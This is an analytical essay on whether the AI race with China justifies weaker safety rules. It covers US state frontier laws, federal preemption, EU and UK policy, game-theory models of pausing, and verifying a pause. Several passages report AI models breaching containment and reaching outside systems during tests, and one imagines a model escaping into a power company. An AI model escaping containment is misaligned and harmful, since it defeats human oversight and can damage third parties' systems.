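Governments can require precautions that competing companies won't promise on their own. The usual objection is that such requirements would make the country lose the race. This argument has three premises: rules slow domestic developers, foreign rivals won't adopt similar rules, and losing the lead would do more harm than the rules prevent. All three must hold for a given rule, so the argument can be right about some laws but not others.

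### What rules cost developers

A rule can require a developer to spend money, assign staff or delay a release. American state laws on frontier models mostly require documents, such as a published safety plan and reports of serious incidents. If a developer employed 50 people to produce them, at $1 million a year each, the cost would be $50 million a year, or 0.07 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its pace in the third quarter of 2026. A law that made developers wait three months for a permit for every model would burden them far more, because most have a lead of only a few months.

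Cost estimates for broader laws vary a lot, as forecasts made before the EU passed its AI Act show. In 2021 the European Commission expected the Act to add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. High-risk systems are those used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes such rules, put the cost to Europe at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's estimate replied that this figure applied the costs to far too many systems.

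Economists found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after Europe's privacy regulation took effect in 2018, and that launches of new apps fell by half. Fixed legal costs are hardest for small developers to absorb. The state laws on frontier models largely avoid this problem because their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

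Investors may expect future rules to cost more. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) links a $2.5 trillion sell-off of technology shares to the November 2026 midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January. But limits on new data centres could worry investors as much as safety rules do, and a few days of falling prices aren't enough to distinguish the two concerns.

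The claim that rules slow developers is therefore weak for laws that require a handful of very large companies to provide documents, but much stronger for laws that cover thousands of businesses or make a developer wait for permission.

### What China requires of its own developers

China regulated chatbots before the United States did. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the service could influence public opinion. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. The Wire China describes further steps, including work on a general AI law since mid-2023 and a 2024 Communist Party resolution that proposed a system for overseeing AI security. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

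China does regulate its AI developers, but its binding rules mainly protect political control, public order and privacy. Its guidance on catastrophic risks has been largely voluntary, so there is some basis for the American fear that China won't copy a law on catastrophic risk.

Chinese officials evidently weigh safety and control against speed too, and they have softened their rules to help the country's companies. The draft of the 2023 rules required training data to be true and accurate, but the final version only required developers to take effective measures to improve it. That version also exempted research that a company doesn't offer to the public, so the rules probably do little to slow work on new models.

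The argument also depends on the rival being abroad, but most leading American developers' closest competitors are other American developers. A law that covers all of them, like the common rule in Gan's model, changes their ranking very little. The argument holds only to the extent that such a law would help Chinese companies gain on the whole group.

### What a lost lead would cost

A rule does more good than harm, on this reasoning, if

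fall in chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe > rise in chance of losing the lead × cost of losing it.

If losing the lead to China would be a quarter as bad as a catastrophe, a rule that lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth having as long as it raises the chance of losing the lead by less than four points. If the new leader would also be more careless, and so 10 points more likely to cause a catastrophe, losing the lead would be 0.35 times as bad as a catastrophe (0.25 + 0.10). The rule would then be worth having only if it raised the chance of losing the lead by less than about three points.

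People who make the race argument tend to treat the harm from losing the race as enormous and the harm that rules prevent as small. Nobody knows the true size of either, and they rarely offer estimates. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked competition itself among the most severe AI risks, which makes it hard to justify counting only the danger of going too slowly. The experts also judged AI users and the general public to be the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments to be the most responsible for addressing them. So most of the people arguing over this trade-off are not the ones a mistake would harm most.

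A more practical test is how much a rule would delay AI development. Reporting an accident within 15 days causes no delay, and publishing a safety plan causes very little, but a long licensing process could use up the entire American lead of about three months.

### The argument before ChatGPT

American companies used the race argument against other kinds of regulation years before anyone proposed rules for frontier models. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, collects examples from 2017 to 2023 in its timeline *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*.

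- In August 2018 Mark Zuckerberg argued that privacy rights would make American technology fall behind its Chinese competitors.
- In May 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, answered calls to break up large companies by saying that China's were "not going to be broken up".
- In September 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust law would help China. A week later the press revealed their ties to the technology industry.
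- In April 2023 Senator Mike Rounds and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, said that a pause in AI development would help competitors such as China.

The timeline shows that speakers easily adapted the argument, applying it in turn to privacy, antitrust and AI safety, but it can't show how much the argument mattered. Congress did not pass the main antitrust bills of that period, but the companies had also lobbied hard against them, and Senate leaders never scheduled a vote.

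The AI Now Institute chose examples that fit its theme, but one of them shows that rivalry with China can also be a reason to regulate. President Biden's competition order of July 2021 stated that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home, "not the tolerance of domestic monopolization".

### Attempts to block state AI laws

Congress had passed no general AI law by 2025, so states wrote their own. Opponents of the state laws then asked the federal government for preemption, where federal law overrides state law.

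| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in the budget bill | The House passed it 215–214; the Senate removed it 99–1 |
| December 2025 | Similar measure for the annual defence bill | Supporters failed to get it in |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but no state law has fallen in court because of it |
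| March 2026 | White House request that Congress preempt state laws | No statute |
| April 2026 | Justice Department support for a lawsuit against Colorado | Colorado replaced its law before any ruling |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a draft with three years of preemption | Its sponsors moved on to the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Proposed policy statement by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Still a proposal |
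| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption | Pending |

The House's ban, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*, barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation" on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the House made late changes, including an exemption for laws with criminal penalties.

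Senators rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, a state that regulated AI models could lose its share of $500 million in new broadband funding. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the responsible committee, defended the measure as a way to stop states from "strangling AI deployment with EU-style regulation". He and fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years and protect some laws on children and artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, saying it could still let large technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives".

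Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had opposed the ban, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement by the Democratic members of the Senate Commerce Committee. The final margin overstates the opposition. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* names Thom Tillis as the only senator who voted to keep the ban, so even Cruz voted to remove it once it was certain to lose. Still, the Republican-controlled Senate had refused to put the race ahead of child protection and the rights of states.

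President Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, says the country is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. At the signing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "pass/fail versus China", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation*. But the order's other reasons have little to do with China. It objects to fifty different sets of rules, to laws that supposedly put ideological bias into models, and to states that regulate beyond their borders.

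The order required the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose some broadband money. It also required the White House to draft a proposal for Congress that would not preempt state laws on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. In the resulting framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" or run against the strategy "to achieve global AI dominance", according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

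Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes his campaign against each federal step. In July 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC also lacks the authority to override state laws.

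Colorado is the administration's clearest success. Its 2024 law required companies to guard against AI discrimination in important decisions. xAI sued, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the people affected. EPIC says the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit was about discrimination rather than the AI race, but *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, by the lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, connects it to the administration's wish to win that race. Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025 after businesses complained, so it might have weakened the law without federal pressure.

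### From blocking rules to writing them

By the summer of 2026, the debate in Congress had moved from whether to regulate frontier models to who should regulate them. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would impose federal duties on developers and preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A view from DC* calls the draft's rules arguably stronger than the states', though they rely on private auditors and give no federal agency a veto over a model. State attorneys general would share enforcement with the federal government under the draft, as the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) explains.

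Sources disagreed about which state laws the draft would override. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, while the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. In the same article, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

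The sponsors narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The bill would stop states from adding new duties for developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave them free to protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, in a statement collected by Capitol Releases. On 19 November Trahan went further and proposed keeping any state law more protective than the federal one.

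Even Cruz has shifted his position somewhat. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that in September he was working on an AI safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. People familiar with the talks attributed the effort largely to an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Recent cyber incidents had also increased concern about losing control of frontier models. Nothing about China had made the race seem less urgent, so the shift suggests that visible dangers can outweigh the race argument.

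### The state laws that passed anyway

Three states adopted laws on frontier models while Washington was trying to stop them.

| Law | Developers covered | Main duties | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Those training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
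| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. These laws work mainly by making information public and by giving officials and courts written promises that they can hold companies to.

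California's AI law, SB 53, relies on disclosure and is weaker than the bill that preceded it. That bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to yearly audits. OpenAI opposed it partly over its effect on American competitiveness and national security. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but gave a different reason, saying that it regulated models based on their size and cost rather than on how people used them. He signed SB 53 a year later.

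New York also weakened its law before it was final. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated much lower fines, dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by technology investors, campaigned against the bill's sponsor and said that laws like his would help China win. Its pressure may have contributed to the changes, but a wish to match California explains the final wording at least as well. Trump's order against state laws did not deter Hochul, who signed the act days later.

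Illinois then adopted stricter rules. Its law, signed in July 2026, requires audits, one of the duties that California lost when its governor vetoed SB 1047. The latest of the three state acts is therefore the strictest, which suggests that the race argument has not steadily weakened state law.

### Europe and Britain

In Europe, the race argument is about catching up. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and a month later Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report blaming complicated regulation for part of Europe's weakness in technology. In February 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. In November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. By the spring of 2026 the European Parliament and the member states had both backed a delay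 until December 2027 for most of these systems and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The Commission also proposed lighter duties. For example, companies would no longer have to ensure that their staff understood AI, and more medium-sized firms could use the simpler paperwork meant for small ones. These changes were openly meant to improve competitiveness, but the delay also had a practical cause. The technical standards describing how to comply were late, and rules that companies don't know how to follow are expensive and provide little protection.

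The changes relaxed Europe's demands on ordinary businesses far more than on the companies in the AI race, and largely kept the rules for the most capable models. Since August 2025, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, have had to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or about $2 billion at Anthropic's recent pace of sales.

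Britain has postponed legislation instead of weakening it. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models. Ministers then delayed the bill several times, and in early 2025 the Guardian reported that they wanted to align with the Trump administration. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a bill, but Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

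This is a milder version of the premise about foreign rivals, that Britain should not adopt binding rules until other countries do. It has some logic for Britain, because the American owner of its one major frontier laboratory, Google DeepMind, could move work elsewhere. But every country can use the same reasoning, and if they all wait for an agreement, none will have a law to offer as a model.

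### Whether rules can help a country compete

Supporters of regulation also appeal to AI leadership. Obernolte says the FRONTIER Act will ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office calls both innovation and guardrails "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". They argue that rules prevent accidents that would set developers back and that customers prefer products they can trust.

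Accidents do slow companies down. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 after breaches of containment, for a total of more than three weeks. A rule that prevented both breaches could have delayed the company by three weeks and still left it no further behind. But California's law was already in force and prevented neither. A law that requires a company to publish its plans can do little about dangers the plans overlook.

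A serious accident can also hurt companies that had no part in it. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in 2011, Germany shut eight of its nuclear reactors within months. A comparable AI disaster might bring much harsher laws than the ones companies now resist, so careful developers have a commercial reason to want careless developers regulated. This argument is plausible but untested, because no AI accident has yet been that bad.

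There is less evidence that trust brings sales. Segal warns that a government that oversteps in its dealings with AI companies would erode foreign trust in American technology, which could also drive customers away. Chinese open-weight models have won foreign customers who distrust China. If strict rules attracted business by themselves, Europe should be doing better than it is. But Europe's shortage of capital and compute long predates the AI Act, so its weakness doesn't prove that rules drive developers away either.

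The claim that rules help a country compete is about as speculative as the claim that they make it lose the race. The first claim is most convincing for rules that prevent accidents and place little burden on anyone.

### What voters think of the trade

In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, 80 percent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred maximum speed with fewer rules. The result is more credible because the survey's sponsor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, promotes American leadership over China and had little reason to want this answer.

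Other surveys had similar results. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58 percent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. When the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposed the ban on state laws, asked voters about the ban, opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one.

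The survey questions present an easier choice than the one politicians describe. Gallup mentioned slower development but not the possibility that China would overtake the United States, and some people might have answered differently if Gallup had mentioned it. The surveys also predate the incidents of 2026, which may have increased support for rules. Even a large majority has limited influence if few people base their vote on the issue, and Smith notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign.

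### Weaker law or different law

The race argument has not stopped American states from regulating frontier models. The number of states with such laws rose from none to three between September 2025 and July 2026, while the administration was calling for victory over China. These laws require disclosure, reports and, in Illinois, audits, but none requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. The race argument is strongest against rules that cause delay, and it has probably helped to keep such rules out.

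The laws weakened most were Colorado's and the European rules for high-risk systems, which deal mainly with discrimination and everyday harms. Concern about the frontier race doesn't easily explain this, since a Colorado employer's hiring software has little to do with whether the United States develops superintelligence before China. These laws affect many more businesses than frontier laws do, and the dispute over discrimination also divided American politicians by party. Frontier laws burden a few rich companies, some of which, including Anthropic, have supported them. The number of businesses a law affects therefore predicts its fate better than its importance to the race does.

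In the United States, the argument has also shifted the debate over AI regulation to Washington. People who say the country will lose the race if it has fifty sets of state rules have to explain why one good national law would not solve the problem, and several of them are now helping to write one. That law could still be weaker than the state laws it replaces. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must survive a veto by a president who wants light regulation. Whether states can still pass stricter rules will depend on whether the federal law sets a minimum standard or a maximum one.

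## Attempts to agree on a slower pace

A national law can slow every developer in one country, but slowing the foreign rivals that politicians worry about most takes an agreement. In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI's advance so that safety research and institutions can catch up. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Game theory can help show when rivals who say they want to slow down would actually do so.

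### When two companies would both hold back

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can choose any speed from a complete stop to full speed, and change it at any time. A safety threshold, representing the level of AI that researchers and institutions can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster can happen at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

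Each firm earns more as its own ability rises and less as its rival's does. Suppose progress at full speed adds 20 percent a year to a firm's own profits and takes 10 percent a year from its rival's, and the safety threshold rises at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until a disaster happens. If both advance only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent a year and there is no danger. The firms' choice then depends on how likely racing is to cause a disaster.

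- If the risk is below 5 percent a year, the extra growth from racing is worth more than the safety it costs. Each firm would break a promise to hold back.
- If it is between 5 and 10 percent, both firms would be better off holding back together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- If it is above 10 percent, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that is ahead would rather slow to the threshold's pace for a while, even against a rival that never slows. It gives up 10 points of its own growth and escapes a larger risk.

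In general, the lower limit is (1 − *g*)(α − β) and the upper limit is (1 − *g*)α, where *g* is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, α is the growth a firm gets from its own progress, and β is what it loses from its rival's progress. The risk often rises as firms get further above the threshold, so Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant risk that would make racing equally valuable.

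Slowing down unilaterally can help a firm only if it is ahead, because the danger depends on the more capable firm. If two firms are level and one slows, the danger stays the same and that firm falls behind. Even a leader may not gain. In one example from the middle range, a leader that waits for its rival to catch up and then resumes racing earns about 1.5 percent less than one that races throughout.

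Firms give up less by holding back when safety progress is faster. If the threshold rose at 80 percent of full speed, the two limits in the example would fall to 2 and 4 percent. Gan, by contrast, found that better safety research led racing labs to speed up. The labs in his model choose their research share once, whereas these firms can respond to each other over time, which lets them make their restraint conditional.

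How early the firms start also matters. With a constant risk of 7 percent a year and firms that discount future profits by 15 percent a year, both will pause for up to about 20 months to let safety catch up if both are already above the threshold. If they would have to wait longer, they prefer to keep racing and accept the risk.

Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their models can do, because one firm can race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. By the time the rival notices and responds, the firm that cheated has a lasting lead. With the same numbers, restraint can last with a delay of almost five years if the risk is 7 percent, but only about one year if the risk is 5.5 percent. It fails however short the delay is if the risk is below 5 percent, and can last with any delay if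 the risk is above 10 percent. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies, as METR's now do, could shorten the delay by revealing progress before release.

Real developers don't know where the threshold is, and they disagree about the danger. A company that puts the risk at 2 percent a year will race against one that puts it at 20 percent, and openness about their AI models won't settle that disagreement. But the firms in the theoretical model care only about their own profits, and executives who also care about everyone else's losses would hold back more readily.

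### When a country would rather stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask a similar question about two states. Each either races towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but it progresses more slowly. The states' choices fall into four possible patterns, depending on how far apart they are in the race, how much the winner gains over the loser, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain they are about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

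| Pattern | Leading state | Following state | When it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses | Both fear catastrophe so much that racing isn't worth it |
| Trust | Pauses if the follower does | Pauses if the leader does | Both prefer a joint pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races | The leader expects to win anyway, and the follower sees a small chance to overtake |
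| Preemption | Races | Races | Each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |

A simplified example shows when a state prefers to stop racing. Suppose two equally capable states value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 0 and a catastrophe at −*C*. If only one races, it wins 90 percent of the time.

- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.765 − 0.135*C*. Pausing is better when *C* is above about 2.
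- If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.1 − 0.135*C* and racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15*C*. Pausing is better only when *C* is above about 22.

A state that thinks catastrophe is five times as bad as victory is good should therefore join a pause but not pause alone. Pausing alone only reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 13.5 percent. Tan's pessimistic result about deployment has the same cause. Sharing the benefits of AI helps in both situations. If the loser got half of what the winner gets, the two limits would fall to about 0.5 and 10.

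Roussel and colleagues also find that moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible makes pausing more attractive. They argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But presidents and party leaders would decide whether to pause, and polls of the public are weak evidence of what those leaders believe. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025.

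### The White House accord

The best-known agreement among companies so far contains no limit on speed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six company leaders signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary and has no penalties. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

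1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

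The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. According to the accord's text, laws may eventually make sense. Trump described the accord to reporters as "morally binding". Basu reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks treated the work as finished.

Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because speeding up would still improve a lab's chance of winning as much as before. If audits led every lab in his model to double its safety share from 5 to 10 percent of compute, the labs would again race faster in response, and the risk of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 67.5 percent. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding but still leave each company free to choose its speed.

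The audits could help even if research continues at full pace, because some failures are dangerous at any speed. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, and an auditor who finds a gap in containment can prevent another escape. Gan's model doesn't cover how well such checks work. Audits could also train the inspectors that a later agreement on speed would need. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so rivals may learn little about each other's hidden progress. Fudenberg and Koh's work suggests that publishing information about that progress would do the most to sustain restraint.

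### Whether companies may legally agree

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade unreasonably, and a joint promise to delay better products can look like such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

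The subscribers will need to show that the companies agreed with each other, and similar speeches aren't enough to prove that. But the lawsuit does illustrate a real difficulty with agreeing to slow down. Companies can make vague statements with little legal risk, but these slow nobody down. A precise, enforceable promise to limit research would be far more useful, but also far easier to challenge in court.

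Amodei has asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman has said safety work needn't wait for one. Supporters of a waiver can argue that companies won't discuss specific limits while they risk being sued for it. Opponents can reply that companies allowed to discuss the pace of research could also slow it to protect their profits, since the leaders would have longer to earn back what they spent. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

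Existing law already offers some protection. Gan notes that US Justice Department guidance applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, so courts weigh the benefits of an arrangement against its harm to competition rather than automatically condemning it. He thinks his model supports treating limits on research pace differently from agreements on prices or output, but doesn't prove that an exemption would be harmless. Guidance that lets companies discuss tests, incidents and research limits, but not prices, seems a better first step than a broad exemption. If Congress set the pace, companies wouldn't need a private agreement.

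### Talks between governments

The United States and China have agreed to discuss AI but not to slow its development. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the September 2026 summit set up a channel for reporting incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The White House did not define what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz adds that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

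American officials quickly stressed the limits of the deal. Michael Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Around the time of the summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described what he expected from Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen the following week. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models and create a direct line for serious incidents. Bessent also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command". The plans included no commitment to slow development, according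 to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other can prevent a disaster. If an American model escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake the breach for a deliberate attack, and a quick call from Washington could prevent retaliation. The channel does much less to help countries agree on a slowdown, because a government can report every accident and still conceal how capable its newest model is. Shared testing methods are more promising, since two countries can't agree to stop at a given level of ability unless they measure it in the same way.

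Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

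Those aims resemble the White House accord more than a moratorium, which may make the compact easier to sign. But Stan reports that the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and a compact without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers.

### What inspectors could check

Countries can't easily verify a promise to stop improving AI, but they can check much of what frontier training needs. The AI Futures Project has proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes how the pause would work. Each side would declare its compute, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only in audited clusters.

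Chips are the easiest place to start, because few companies can make advanced ones and sales leave records. Large data centres are also hard to hide. A hundred thousand H200s need roughly 130 megawatts for their servers alone, so a spy satellite or an inspection of the power grid could reveal them. But ten thousand need about 13 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary industrial site.

It's harder to tell what chips are being used for. A data centre that trains a forbidden model can look much like one that answers customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to its records or equipment. Researchers can also remember a better training method and use it elsewhere. Counting chips can miss some of them, as the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China shows. A treaty would give inspectors powers that customs officers lack, but inspectors would first have to find the chips already missing.

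### Why a pause gets harder to police

Gan asks how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly broke a pause. He first considers a case where the leader stops alone and a follower six months behind keeps going. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader and it has less to copy as it gets closer.

For example, suppose the follower is 30 points behind and gains 5 points a month, 1 from its own research and 4 from copying. At a constant pace, it would catch up in six months. But if copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, the follower gains only 3 points a month once the gap has halved and needs about 12 months to catch up.

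If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but their data centres keep growing. The later a country cheats, the more compute it can put into its secret programme and the sooner it catches up. With compute doubling every six months, the time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause to 5.7 months if it cheats two years later.

Gan combines this with a game in which each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time. A cheat that is caught in time faces an open race and gets 1.0. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating if the chance *q* of being caught in time satisfies

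2.5 ≥ 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be at least 32 percent. Inspectors have less time to reach that figure as the pause goes on, so monitoring has to become more intensive and more expensive. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from a pause over a race.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Does a pause still pay? |
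|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

In this example, the agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. The exact figure means little, since Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration. The effect of changing one assumption at a time is more useful.

| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
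|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The honest country needs two months to restart its research | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It can't start |

Gan's clock depends on the growth of compute, but better algorithms would speed it up too. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would keep 10,000 H200s busy for more than nine months. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed threefold each year, a hidden site of that size could get the same result in about three months a year later, and in about one month a year after that. An agreement that limits operations or chips would therefore have to lower the limit regularly. Algorithmic progress might slow during a pause, but safety researchers would still be looking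 for better methods, some of which would also make models more capable.

Limiting the growth of compute would help more directly. In Gan's model, if both countries also stopped adding chips, the time needed to catch up would no longer shrink. But they would also have to give up data centres that serve ordinary customers, which makes this limit much harder to accept than a ban on some training runs.

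### Whether a pause rewards cheating

Critics of a moratorium say that whoever cheated would take the lead over those who complied. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". One precedent is the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a huge weapons programme.

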